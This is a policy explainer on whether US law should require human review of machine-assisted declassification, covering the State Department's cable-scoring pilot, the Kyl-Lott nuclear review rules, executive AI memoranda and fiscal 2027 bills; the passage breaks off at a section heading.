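# Requiring human review of machine-assisted declassification: the policy debate

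## How secret records are declassified and where software is used

Declassification is the official decision that information no longer needs protection as a national security secret. In the United States, federal agencies make that decision mostly about old records, and for decades their staff read paper records to make it. Digital records now arrive faster than staff can read them. Some agencies have therefore adopted machine-assisted declassification, in which software sorts records, flags passages or proposes a decision to release or withhold. The policy debate is about whether Congress should enact a human review mandate for that software, which would require a person to examine a record, or the software's proposal, before a decision takes effect.

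The State Department was the first US agency to use machine learning (software that picks up patterns from past examples) in declassification. It began with diplomatic cables, the official reports that embassies send to Washington. The department reviews over 100,000 cables a year and will have to review more than 650,000 by 2030, according to Jeffery Charlston, chief of its Systematic Review Program, in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). A cable is therefore a good record to follow through declassification.

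The rules for declassification come more from presidential orders than from statutes. Most classified records stayed secret indefinitely before 1995, as James David recounted in *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (2013). President Clinton's 1995 order introduced automatic declassification, under which permanent historical records lose their classified status after 25 years, even if no one has reviewed them, unless an agency has exempted them. The current version of the order is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009).

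### One cable from storage to release

In a hypothetical cable from June 1998, marked Secret, an embassy reports a talk with a foreign minister and repeats a paragraph from a CIA report. The 25-year rule applies to the cable only because the National Archives has judged such cables worth keeping permanently. According to David, about 8 percent of classified records have that status.

The deadline is December 31, 2023, the last day of the year in which the cable turns 25. Until then, the order lets four kinds of official declassify it: the person who first classified it, if still in the same post; that person's successor; a supervisor of either; and anyone with written delegation from the agency's leadership. Charlston's program does the review at State. At the deadline, the cable is declassified automatically unless someone has acted to withhold it, so a reviewer who finds nothing sensitive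 can let the date pass. A law requiring a person to approve each "decision to declassify" might therefore not apply to the cable, because no one has to make that decision.

To keep the cable secret, State has to claim an exemption. The order lists nine grounds, each covering information whose release should "clearly and demonstrably" be expected to do a particular harm. The two that best fit a cable are exposing a confidential human source and seriously harming relations with a foreign government. Reviewers cannot apply these grounds at their own discretion, because *Automatic declassification* in the Code of Federal Regulations makes approved declassification guides the sole basis for exempting specific information. A guide lists what must stay secret, with the ground for each item and a date for its eventual release.

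The agency must submit its guide to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel at least a year before the deadline. The Panel consists of senior officials from State, Defense, Justice, the National Archives and the offices of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. Without its approval, the records are declassified on schedule, according to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*. An exempted cable normally gets a new declassification date, no later than 50 years after its origin. Agencies can also ask the Panel to keep a whole series of files classified if its contents "almost invariably" qualify for exemption.

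State cannot declassify the CIA paragraph because it contains another agency's information. Officials call the CIA's stake in the cable an "equity". State's reviewer has to spot the equity before the deadline and tab the cable for referral, which sends it to the CIA for a decision on that paragraph. Under *Referrals* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the National Archives notifies the CIA once it has custody of the cable. If the CIA does not answer within one year of that notice, its paragraph loses its classification too.

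David found that in the program's first years, reviewers sometimes failed to refer records to other agencies with equities in them and sometimes declassified nuclear weapons information by mistake, which led Congress to require page-by-page review of many files. If the cable had contained Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act protects, it would have gone to the Department of Energy, and the 25-year rule would not have applied to it.

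If no agency objects, someone marks the cable as declassified and it can go to researchers at the National Archives. State also posts cables on its own website. It published the first batch from its machine-assisted review in late 2023, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024).

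### The institutions

The National Declassification Center, a unit of the National Archives, schedules referrals between agencies, notifies the agencies concerned and develops training for reviewers. Under *Declassification of National Security Information* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency that originated the information decides whether to declassify it, unless that agency has authorized the Archives in writing to apply its guide. The same rules provide for an interagency team of experienced reviewers to check a sample of what agencies have reviewed. Sampling is thus already an accepted way to control the quality of human review, which is relevant to whether it could also be used for software.

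The Information Security Oversight Office, also inside the National Archives, writes the directives that agencies must follow and inspects their programs on site. Its director can require an agency to declassify information that the agency classified in violation of the order, though the decision can be appealed to the President. The director also settles disputes over how long a referral may take.

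The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000 to advise the President, senior officials and Congress itself, has no such powers. The President appoints five of its nine members and congressional leaders appoint four, according to the Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The Board has pressed for automation for years. In *A Vision for the Digital Age* (2020), it complained that the National Declassification Center was underfunded and that the National Archives could not manage "any volume" of classified electronic records.

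### Three routes to release

Automatic declassification covers records in bulk, year by year, without anyone requesting them. It applies only to permanent records that are 25 years old.

A researcher who wants our cable sooner, or after State has exempted it, can ask for a mandatory declassification review. It is "mandatory" because the agency must carry out the review, though it may still refuse release. The request must describe the document well enough for staff to find it with reasonable effort, and an agency that reviewed the same information in the past two years can decline to review it again. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency, and then to the same Appeals Panel that approves exemptions. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the agency to give written reasons for a denial.

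The third route is the Freedom of Information Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes it as possibly "of limited use" for declassification, because the Act exempts properly classified information from release. A requester can still argue that the information no longer meets the standard for classification and, unlike with the other two routes, can sue if the agency refuses.

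The routes also differ in whether the reviewer must redact. When someone requests a record, the agency must black out what is still secret and release the rest. When David wrote in 2013, most agencies in the automatic program worked "pass-fail", withholding a whole document if a single word still merited classification. Only the CIA redacted. The current directive encourages redaction in the automatic program but does not require it. Software that sorts whole records therefore suits the automatic program, while requests need software that can find the sensitive sentence. A mandate for "declassification review" in general would cover both kinds of work, whether or not its drafters intended that.

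### What software can do, and where a person could come in

Software can enter the process at several depths. The table sets out five, with the points at which a law could require a person.

| Task | What happens to the cable | Where a law could require a person |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A query finds it among all cables that mention the CIA | To read each result, or to approve the query |
| Sorting by risk | It receives a score for how likely it is to need protection | To read everything above a cut-off, or to set the cut-off |
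| Flagging passages | The software highlights the CIA paragraph | To rule on each highlighted passage, or to read the unmarked text as well |
| Proposing a decision | The software labels it "release" or "withhold" | To confirm every proposal, or only proposals of one kind |
| Deciding alone | The label takes effect without anyone opening the cable | To check a random sample of decisions, before or after release |

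State's reviewers have long used keyword searches to locate other agencies' information. The department has also used a machine-learning model that scores each cable. State Department slides (2024) show that a score close to 0 means "likely declassify" and one close to 1 means "likely exempt". In the pilot, cables that scored between 0 and 0.1 were candidates for release, according to Information Today. Charlston's article reports that the model placed 72,891 of the 1998 cables in the release pile and 1,427 in the withhold pile. The model could not place another 47,218, often because they contained another agency's information.

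The role people played next is less clear than the department's language suggests. Charlston wrote that human experts exercise "final judgment" and that reviewers validate every decision to withhold. Officials told Government Executive (2023) that people read the undecided cables and a random subset of the other two piles. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) lists four tasks for which humans are "always" in the loop: labelling training examples, checking quality, reading cables the model can't classify confidently, and noticing when the cables' topics drift from those in the training data. According to the same slides, the software cut the volume that people review by 80 percent.

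These statements can be true together only if nobody opens most of the cables in the release pile. If a cable scores 0.04 and is not in the random sample, the software's proposal becomes the decision, and the bottom two rows of the table no longer differ. State can still truthfully describe the whole arrangement as human review. A statute requiring "a human in the loop" would probably allow it, but one requiring a person to examine each record would end it.

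A high score also doesn't provide a legal ground for withholding a cable. The directive ties every exemption to an approved guide, but State's data scientists trained the model on reviewers' past choices to declassify or exempt. A score of 0.95 means the cable resembles ones reviewers withheld. Someone still has to find the entry in the guide that justifies withholding this one, which is an argument for involving a person at that step even where the software is accurate.

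Other agencies are trying their own tools. The CIA demonstrated several to the Public Interest Declassification Board in July 2025. On October 5, 2026, the Pentagon ordered a small trial, within 180 days, of software that helps decide what to classify in the first place, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon memo orders AI classification pilot within 180 days*.

### The two errors and how to count them

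Any reviewer, human or machine, can wrongly release information that still needs protection or wrongly withhold information that could be released. The Obama administration's order prohibits both errors, and officials face sanctions for negligence in either case, but a wrongful release is harder to correct. People can still request a withheld record and appeal a refusal. An agency can reclassify a released record only if the agency head personally approves it in writing and the information can be recovered without drawing undue attention to it, which is hard to imagine for a file on a public website.

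Two measures describe how well a reviewer finds sensitive records. Recall is the share of truly sensitive records that the reviewer or program finds. Precision is the share of records flagged as sensitive that truly are. Imagine a pile of 100 records, of which 10 are sensitive. A program flags 12 of them, and 9 of the 12 are sensitive. Then

- recall is 9 out of 10, or 90 percent, and the one missed record becomes a wrongful release;
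- precision is 9 out of 12, or 75 percent, and the other three flagged records become wrongful withholdings.

The program was right about 96 of the 100 records, an accuracy higher than both its precision and its recall. Overall accuracy is misleading when sensitive records are rare. A program that flagged nothing would be right about 90 of the 100 records but have a recall of zero. The share of release decisions that are correct is misleading for the same reason. Of the 88 records the program let through, 87 were harmless, which is nearly 99 percent, but it missed one of the 10 sensitive records.

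Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the agency lowers the score at which the program flags a record, so that it now flags 30, including all 10 sensitive ones. Recall rises to 100 percent and precision falls to 33 percent. No sensitive records are released, but 20 harmless ones stay closed. Whoever sets the cut-off has to judge how many harmless records it is worth withholding to prevent one leak. That person makes the judgment once for the whole pile, perhaps without reading any of the records.

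The arithmetic depends on knowing which 10 records are sensitive. In practice, the benchmark is usually an earlier human decision, which may be wrong. Pass-fail review also hides unnecessary withholding, because withholding a ten-page document that contains one secret name counts as correct even though nearly all of it could have been released.

Reviewers can catch only the errors in the records that a mandate requires them to read. In the earlier example, a reviewer who reads only the 12 records the program flagged can clear the three harmless ones for release but will never see the sensitive record the program missed. To find that record, someone has to read the 88 marked for release, which is over seven times the work. Reading a random sample of the 88 takes less work and can show roughly how often the program misses sensitive records, but the sample will probably not include the missed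 record. A sample of 10 would include it about one time in nine.

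## What US law already requires a person to review

No federal statute expressly requires a person to check what declassification software proposes. The closest rule predates the software and covers only nuclear weapons information. Since 1998, agencies have had to review old records page by page for that information before declassifying them under the 25-year program, unless the records are very unlikely to contain any. The Energy Department later re-examined files that other agencies had already released and reported its findings to Congress.

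### The Kyl-Lott amendments

Congress responded to the mistaken releases of nuclear information that David described by enacting two amendments. Senator Jon Kyl's became section 3161 of the *Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999*, and Senator Trent Lott's became section 3149 of the defense act for fiscal 2000.

The Kyl amendment bars an agency from declassifying a record in the automatic program until it has reviewed the record "on a page-by-page basis" to make sure that it contains no Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. Restricted Data includes information about weapon design and the production of nuclear material. Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name, mostly concerns the military's handling of finished weapons, such as their number, location and power.

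An agency can skip the page-by-page review for records that are "highly unlikely" to contain either kind of information. Congress did not define the phrase. It left the criteria to a plan that the Secretary of Energy and the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, had to write in consultation with other agencies. The plan also had to cover:

- the training, supervision and evaluation of reviewers, so that they would recognize nuclear information;
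- the extent to which agencies would use "automated declassification technologies" to prevent mistaken releases;
- periodic checks by the Energy Department on whether agencies were complying;
- a procedure for settling disagreements between agencies;
- money, staff and a timetable.

A reviewer who finds nuclear information can't clear the record. The Secretary of Energy and the head of the agency that holds it have to decide together whether it is suitable for declassification.

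The Lott amendment extended the rule to records that agencies had judged suitable for declassification before the Kyl amendment became law on October 17, 1998. The Energy Department's reviewers therefore had to go back to files already open to researchers at the National Archives.

For most of their history, the two amendments stood in title 50 of the U.S. Code, at sections 2672 and 2673. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) repealed section 2672 and moved its contents to title 10, which covers the armed forces. The page-by-page rule is now 10 U.S.C. 6232, *Protection Against Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*. Anyone who wants to amend the rule for files that agencies had cleared before 1998 would need to trace the old section 2673 separately.

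The rule, the exception and the plan stayed the same after the move, except that the text now cites the Obama order instead of the Clinton order. The reporting duties have shrunk. In 1998 the Energy Department had to notify Congress within 30 days of each mistaken release. A later version, which the National Archives reproduces from the U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*, required quarterly reports instead. The reports are now due only in even-numbered years, and the department no longer has to send Congress summaries of its compliance checks.

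### Whether software could do the reviewing

The current section does not mention a human reader. It assigns the duty to "the agency having custody of the record", so an agency that ran a program over every page could claim to have reviewed the record page by page.

The amendment's history gives that claim some support. The Senate's version would have required agencies to make a "visual inspection" of all records over 25 years old. The House and Senate negotiators dropped that phrase, according to the conference report on U.S. Congress' *Protection Against Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1998). A program could more plausibly review each page than make a visual inspection. The negotiators also included automated technologies among the plan's subjects, so they evidently expected agencies to use some.

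Other parts of the text support the view that a person must read the records. The plan has to provide for training "personnel" so that "such personnel recognize" nuclear information, which would make little sense if nobody had to look at the records. In 1998, page-by-page review meant that staff went through the pages themselves, and the negotiators wrote that they wanted "greater review and scrutiny" before bulk releases. On this view, Congress meant the automated technologies as a safeguard in addition to human reading.

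The case for a human reader seems stronger. A simpler explanation for the loss of "visual inspection" is that the negotiators replaced the Senate's proposal to inspect every old record with a rule that let agencies skip the low-risk ones. They may not have considered whether people or machines would inspect the rest. But the text doesn't settle the question, and an agency lawyer could defend either position.

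Agencies could more easily use software under the "highly unlikely" exception. The plan sets "the criteria and process" for deciding which records qualify, and the statute doesn't require a person to make that decision. The conference report described exempting whole "records series", meaning files that an agency keeps together, but the enacted text refers to "a record". A model that scored documents one at a time could therefore make the decision if the plan allowed it. The page-by-page review would then not apply to any record the model scored as safe.

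The Kyl amendment covers State's cables as much as it covers Army files. If nobody opened most of the 72,891 cables that State's model put in the release pile, State has to argue either that the model's scan was a page-by-page review or that the cables came under the exception. Diplomatic files do not obviously fit the exception. In one batch of released records, the Department of Energy found nuclear information in 66 State documents from 1966 to 1973, mostly about where the United States stored its weapons. Cables from 1998 may well contain less of it, but someone would have to establish that.

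### What the Energy Department found in released files

That batch came to about 1.28 million pages, which the State and Defense Departments and the National Archives had declassified between 1995 and 2000. Energy Department staff found 489 documents containing nuclear information, with 96 pages of Restricted Data and 478 pages of Formerly Restricted Data.

A later report from August 2006 had a higher yield, with 736 pages containing nuclear information out of just over 465,000. Aftergood (2006) summarized it in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* for the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long criticized excessive secrecy.

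Aftergood also passed on the costs of the whole effort, which the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, had obtained from the Energy Department. Since 1999 the department had reviewed 204 million pages for nearly $22 million and found 2,766 documents containing classified nuclear information. William Burr of the Archive calculated that this came to almost $8,000 per document found and around $3,300 per page found. He put the cost of reviewing a page at about 9 cents, though his own totals give nearly 11.

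| | Earlier Department of Energy report | Report of August 2006 | Whole effort, 1999 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages examined | 1,281,000 | just over 465,000 | 204 million |
| Pages with nuclear information | 574 | 736 | about 6,700 (implied by Burr's cost per page) |
| Share of pages examined | 0.045% | 0.16% | 0.003% |

The rates in the last column are puzzlingly far apart. About one page in 30,000 contained nuclear information across the whole effort, compared with one in 2,200 in the earlier report and one in 630 in the August 2006 report. Those two reports may have covered unusually sensitive collections, and "reviewed" may also have meant a less thorough check for most of the 204 million pages. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $50, the 11 cents spent per page pays for about eight seconds, which is enough to glance at a page but not to study it. The $22 million may not have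 paid for people to read all 204 million pages, so it is an uncertain basis for predicting the cost of a human review mandate.

### What these rates show about the earlier reviewers

The 0.045 percent figure is the share of released pages that should have stayed secret. It doesn't show that the reviewers who first cleared the files were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. To know how good they were at finding nuclear information, one also needs to know how much of it they found and held back.

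If the files that yielded the 1.28 million released pages originally contained 5,740 pages of nuclear information, the reviewers caught 5,166 and missed 574, a recall of 90 percent. If the files contained only 600 such pages, the reviewers caught 26 and missed the same 574, a recall of about 4 percent. In both cases, 0.045 percent of the released pages contain nuclear information. The department's report doesn't count the pages the original reviewers withheld, so it can't show whether they caught most of the nuclear information or very little of it.

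It is also unclear whether anyone had reviewed all of these pages. The 1998 conference report refers to "bulk declassification", in which an agency clears a whole body of files at once. Where that happened, a secret page reached the open shelves because of a decision not to review the files, so it is not evidence of how well people review. According to the department's appendix, National Archives staff had declassified 401 of the 489 documents, and a single Army file series accounted for 338. One bad decision about that series could therefore explain more than two thirds of the documents.

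The reviewers who did look at the documents could not rely on the markings. The department found that 470 of the 489 documents were improperly marked, for example with the wrong classification level or no sign that they contained nuclear information, and thought this might have contributed to the releases. Simple software would have the same problem, since a keyword search for the stamp "Restricted Data" would miss any document without the stamp.

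The department worked through different files for the two reports rather than random samples from the same collection, and some files had more nuclear information in them to begin with. The two reports are therefore not evidence that reviewers had become worse or that one set of agencies was more careless than another.

The Energy Department's own comparison has this weakness. Alongside its search of old releases, the department checked 813,000 newly declassified pages and found 45 documents that reviewers had cleared by mistake. That is one document per 18,000 pages, against one per 2,600 in the older releases. The department credited its training courses, which 1,962 people from other agencies had attended. Training may well have helped, but a newer batch with little nuclear information in it would have produced the same drop without any training. Whatever caused the drop, the check stopped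 those 45 documents from reaching the public.

All of these counts depend on the Energy Department's judgment being correct. Its staff applied the classification guidance in force when they searched, which may have differed from the guidance the original reviewers used. The department's staff presumably missed some pages too, which would make the true rates higher.

### Was it worth it?

The 1998 negotiators presented the Kyl amendment as a modest correction to the Clinton order, which they feared did not adequately protect nuclear information. They wrote that they supported efforts to reduce the volume of classified records and did "not intend this provision to slow down" that work. They also wrote that the President must make sure agencies had enough money for the reviews.

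The Federation of American Scientists called the amendment a "major setback" and predicted that it would stop all automatic declassification for at least several months. The prediction followed from the text, because the page-by-page duty began at once, but the "highly unlikely" exception became available only 60 days after the plan reached Congress, and nobody had written the plan yet. The conference report acknowledged that the amendment would halt bulk declassification in the meantime. A year later Congress capped the Defense Department's spending on automatic declassification at the $51 million the department had already planned, and asked for an estimate of how far the deadline would have to move.

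The Restricted Data in the pages mostly concerned weapons of the 1950s and 1960s. The Energy Department defended the search by arguing that these older designs are less sophisticated, so a country building its first bomb could copy them more easily than modern ones. It added that information on past deployments could harm relations with countries that had hosted American weapons.

Burr found the effort to retrieve weapon designs "understandable", though he doubted that an adversary would have found them among so many archived records. He objected mainly to the guidelines, which he thought led the department to impound documents of little or no sensitivity.

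The department's own figures partly support Burr. Five out of six pages in the earlier report contained only the less technical Formerly Restricted Data, such as storage locations and stockpile numbers from decades before. The department also withdrew whole documents, 489 of them, with 4,886 pages in total. Researchers therefore lost access, at least for a time, to more than 4,300 pages with no nuclear information so that the department could protect 574. But the 96 pages of Restricted Data included details of thermonuclear design and the mass of fissile material in weapons, and very few pages of that kind would be enough to justify $22 million. The department described what an adversary could do with such pages but cited no case of anyone doing it. Page counts can't settle the argument without a rating of how harmful each page was.

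### Other statutes on reviewing old records

The defense act for fiscal 2000 also contained a condition that is broader than the Lott amendment but gets less attention. Under section 1041(c), Defense Department records that have not been reviewed for declassification do not lose their classification automatically unless the Secretary of Defense certifies to Congress that this would not harm national security. Section 3173(b) set a similar rule for Energy Department records that were unreviewed when the act passed. Both sections cover secrets of every kind, not only nuclear ones, and reverse the automatic program's default for those records. Like the Kyl amendment, they require review without specifying a human reviewer. The 1999 text sets no expiry date for either condition, so a drafter needs to check whether they still apply.

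50 U.S.C. 3350a, *Promoting efficient declassification review*, applies when an agency finds classified records more than 25 years old while handling a Freedom of Information Act request or a mandatory declassification review. The head of the agency must review each such record and prepare it for the National Declassification Center to declassify and release. To avoid this, the agency head must certify to Congress that declassifying parts of the record would harm national security or expose sources and methods, and must explain why.

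This section would apply if a researcher asked for our 1998 cable today. It makes a named official responsible for the review, which is closer to a human review mandate than anything in the Kyl amendment. But agency heads don't read requested cables themselves, and the section directs them to act "in accordance with existing processes". If those processes include software, the section doesn't require anyone to check it.

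Two more recent provisions push agencies towards automation. Section 1759 of the defense act for fiscal 2020 required the Pentagon to report how it would reduce its backlog of historical records and to include a plan for using technologies such as artificial intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Must Produce Plan for Declassification* noted that the provision came with no new money and no fallback if the Pentagon failed. An earlier House version would have required similar reports from the CIA and the State Department, but the final bill did not. The Pentagon released its report in October 2021.

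The Sensible Classification Act of 2023 includes a provision on government-wide technology. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and bills, reproduces the wording from a Senate version of that year's intelligence bill, which it marks as defunct, so a drafter should quote the enacted text. In AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Sec. 758*, the head of the Office of Electronic Government has one year to research a machine-learning system for classification and declassification that agencies could share, and to recommend one to the President. The official must consult the Public Interest Declassification Board and the head of the National Declassification Center, among others. The President then sends Congress a classified report on whether to adopt the recommended system. The section contains nothing about who should check the system's decisions.

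### Executive rules on artificial intelligence

Federal agencies must also follow the White House's general rules on AI, mainly those in Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum requires agencies to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on, among other things, "information marked as sensitive or classified by the Federal Government". A program whose label is enough to release a cable would seem to qualify.

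An agency using high-impact AI must test it before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and "ensure human oversight, intervention, and accountability". It must stop using software that doesn't comply. These requirements would rarely amount to a human review mandate for declassification.

The biggest obstacle is that the memorandum does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. By statute, these systems include any that agencies protect at all times under the procedures for classified information. Software that reads classified cables will normally run on such a system. The oversight duties also don't bind the intelligence agencies, which Vought only encouraged to follow them. The CIA's tools would therefore be exempt even if they ran outside a national security system.

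An agency would still have considerable freedom with any declassification tool that the memorandum did cover. The oversight must be "suitable for high-impact use cases", which does not require a person to see each record. State's practice of reading the uncertain cables and a random sample of the others might well be enough. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, but the waiver must be recertified each year, reported to the budget office and, where the law allows, summarized publicly. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a researcher could not sue to enforce it.

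Classified systems come under separate policies. The most recent is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of June 2026, which replaced a 2024 memorandum. According to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), it calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to guard advanced models and data centers against foreign adversaries. Neither provision requires a person to check declassification decisions. A president can also withdraw such policies without Congress. M-25-21 replaced an earlier memorandum, M-24-10, so a safeguard that exists only in a memorandum may not outlast the administration that wrote it.

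### The fiscal 2027 bills

Congress could close the gap in this year's intelligence or defense legislation, but none of the published provisions would do so. The bills are not final, and the evidence that they would leave the gap open is stronger for some than for others.

The full list of sections in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) contains one on declassification, Section 307. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to notify the congressional intelligence committees and the Archivist immediately after using a special power to declassify information about intelligence sources, methods or activities. The heads of intelligence agencies would have to do the same after releasing properly classified information because the public interest in it outweighs the need for secrecy. Each notice would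 include a copy of the information.

Section 307 therefore requires notice to Congress after the decision but no review before it. It covers only unusual decisions, which senior officials make deliberately. Our cable would lose its classification at 25 years without notice to Congress, whether a person or a program had reviewed it.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains the bill's eleven sections on AI, none of which concerns the review of declassification decisions. Several deal with the use of AI to choose targets for lethal force, including a requirement to label the AI's output. Section 705 is the closest to declassification. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to report any novel use of AI to the intelligence committees before deployment, and an intelligence agency's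 first use of software that releases records on its own might count as novel. The section would not require anyone to review the software's decisions.

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in a closed session in July 2026. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that it would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, expose how they fund the use of publicly available information and strengthen their inspector general. None of these provisions concerns checking declassification software, but the bill may contain one that the article doesn't mention.

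The two defense bills are H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). No section heading mentions declassification in sections 101 to 613 of the House bill, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The same is true of sections 101 to 803 of the Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026). Section 231 of the House bill would start a pilot program on technologies for proving which person authorized a "consequential" action. Such technology could help an agency show that a named reviewer had approved a release.

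These headings are limited evidence, because a section with a broader title could contain a sentence on declassification. Such a sentence is more likely to appear in the later parts of a defense bill. Congress put the Kyl amendment in section 3161 of its act and the Defense Department's certification rule in section 1041. Last year's defense act also included the annual intelligence and State Department authorization acts as separate divisions, so a provision missing from a committee's bill could still appear in the combined text.

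In autumn 2026, the House and Senate had no combined text. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected the defense authorization and defense spending bills to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Until then, the House and Senate could still add or remove a review requirement.

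## The arguments for and against requiring human review

Whether Congress should require human review is a narrower question than whether people should check declassification software. Someone can believe that checking is wise and still oppose a law about it. The debate mixes three positions:

- human review as good practice, meaning that agencies ought to have people check the software;
- human review as agency policy, meaning that an agency orders its own staff to check and can change the order;
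- human review as a statutory duty, meaning that Congress requires the check and only Congress can end it.

Most officials who have discussed the subject defend good practice or describe their own agency's policy. At a public meeting in June 2024, J.D. Smith, who headed the Pentagon's records and declassification division, and Michael Brundage, a researcher working with him, said that declassification must stay "human-centric" even with AI. Timothy Kootz of the State Department said that his department had designed its pilot to keep people in the loop, but also that the number of cables makes human review unsustainable. His two statements are compatible if people check parts of the process without reading every cable. The Public Interest Declassification Board's summary of the meeting doesn't record any of the three supporting or opposing a statute requiring human review.

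Outside critics have mostly discussed issues other than whether to require human review. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) commented on redaction under the Freedom of Information Act in FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. In September 2026, Lauren Harper argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that Congress should write the rules on secrecy, but she didn't discuss checking software's work. The Public Interest Declassification Board's priorities for 2026 include modernization and more resources, but not requiring human review.

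The argument for a statute therefore relies on premises from people who were arguing for something else. It also requires two assumptions that the argument for human review as good practice does not: that agencies won't keep checking unless a law makes them, and that a law would produce real checks.

### A release cannot be undone

An agency that wrongly withholds a record can release it later, but it can't retrieve the copies that foreign governments have made of a released one. A person should therefore review records before release if they would catch some of the wrongful releases that software misses, and if preventing those releases is worth the reviewer's time. Congress acted on this reasoning for nuclear information when it passed the Kyl amendment. In his American Historical Association article, Charlston described the State Department's review of cables near the model's threshold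 as a "critical safety check against mistaken release."

One reply is that no system can prevent every leak. Panelists at a 2024 conference in New York agreed that the government and the public would have to accept some errors, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025). The panel warned that even "six sigma" accuracy, an industrial standard of 3.4 errors per million, could leave thousands of errors a year. That many errors would require hundreds of millions of decisions a year. At the same rate, reviewing State's 121,536 cables from 1998 would be expected to produce less than one error.

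Withholding also does harm that later release can't repair. The Public Interest Declassification Board has complained that records of the 9/11 Commission remain classified more than two decades after the attacks, against the Commission's wishes. Releasing them now would be too late to inform decisions that voters and officials have already made.

The value of human review before release depends heavily on how rare the secrets the software misses are. Let *q* be the share of records in the release pile that are sensitive, *r* the share of those that a reviewer would catch, and *c* the cost of checking one record. Preventing one wrongful release then costs *c* / (*q* × *r*). Suppose a check costs $5 and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the sensitive records. Each prevented release then costs $6,250 if one record in 1,000 is sensitive, and $625,000 if one in 100,000 is. The formula leaves out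 delay and any harmless records the reviewer withholds by mistake. To use it, Congress would need to know how many secrets the software misses and how much harm a typical one would do after 25 years.

### Sensitivity depends on context

One argument for requiring human review is that a reviewer has to judge an old record by present conditions as well as by what it meant when it was written. Software trained on older decisions may not account for what has changed since, so a person who knows what has changed should make the decision. Charlston accepted both premises, writing that the concerns of 2023 differed from those in the model's training data and that the algorithm "does not actually understand the information it is categorizing". His department concluded that people should guide the software, not that they should read every cable.

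In the most direct reply, reported by Federal News Network in 2024, Smith said that earlier models "weren't quite there" but that his project had found current ones could learn the distinctions required. For example, a program has to distinguish an Agriculture Department document about a "kiloton of grain" from a Pentagon document about a nuclear weapon.

His example is fairly easy because the rest of the document shows which kind of kiloton is meant. It is harder when the relevant fact is outside the document. Suppose our 1998 cable names a junior official who spoke frankly to the embassy and now serves in a hostile government. Releasing the cable has become more dangerous, even though its text hasn't changed. State had reviewers read a sample of the 1998 cables in 2023 and retrained the model on their decisions. That would probably catch a new sensitivity that affects hundreds of cables,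 but it could easily miss one that affects a single official.

A separate problem is that records that look harmless alone can reveal a secret when combined. One cable might say that an unnamed source attended a conference in Geneva, while another names the only person from the source's ministry who went. A person who reads one cable at a time would probably miss the connection, and a program that compares all of them might find it. Outsiders can make such comparisons too. One panelist at the New York conference had heard that people were using AI to fill the gaps in redacted documents. This risk is a good reason to check records against one another, but it does little to support requiring a person to read each one.

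Agencies could find out how much the argument about context matters by having reviewers note when they withhold a record because of something that isn't in its text. If reviewers rarely withhold records on that basis, context is a poor reason to require human review.

### An official must answer for the decision

One argument for requiring human review is that a named official should make and answer for each decision to release or withhold a record. Supporters reason that these decisions are exercises of government power, and that an agency can discipline a negligent official but not a program.

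Harper makes a related argument about classification in general, that senior leaders should pay financial penalties when their agencies habitually overclassify. Cody Venzke of the ACLU told FedScoop that redactions are "a legal question with significant nuance". Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory described one tool in terms of efficiency. According to a separate privacy document, the tool could "independently" code documents as relevant to a request or not. If an agency doesn't disclose that software makes such decisions, requesters won't know whom to hold responsible.

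Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, has made the strongest case that naming a reviewer can weaken accountability. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies on government algorithms in general, not on declassification. He argued that such policies shift blame for a faulty system onto front-line staff. A named reviewer who signs hundreds of proposals a day has less influence over what becomes public than the person who bought the software and set its cut-off, and a law could make that person answerable instead.

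A reviewer's approval means little unless the reviewer has enough time, information and authority to reject the software's proposal. Agencies could publish how often reviewers reject proposals, which would help show whether reviewers have all three.

### Software repeats past secrecy

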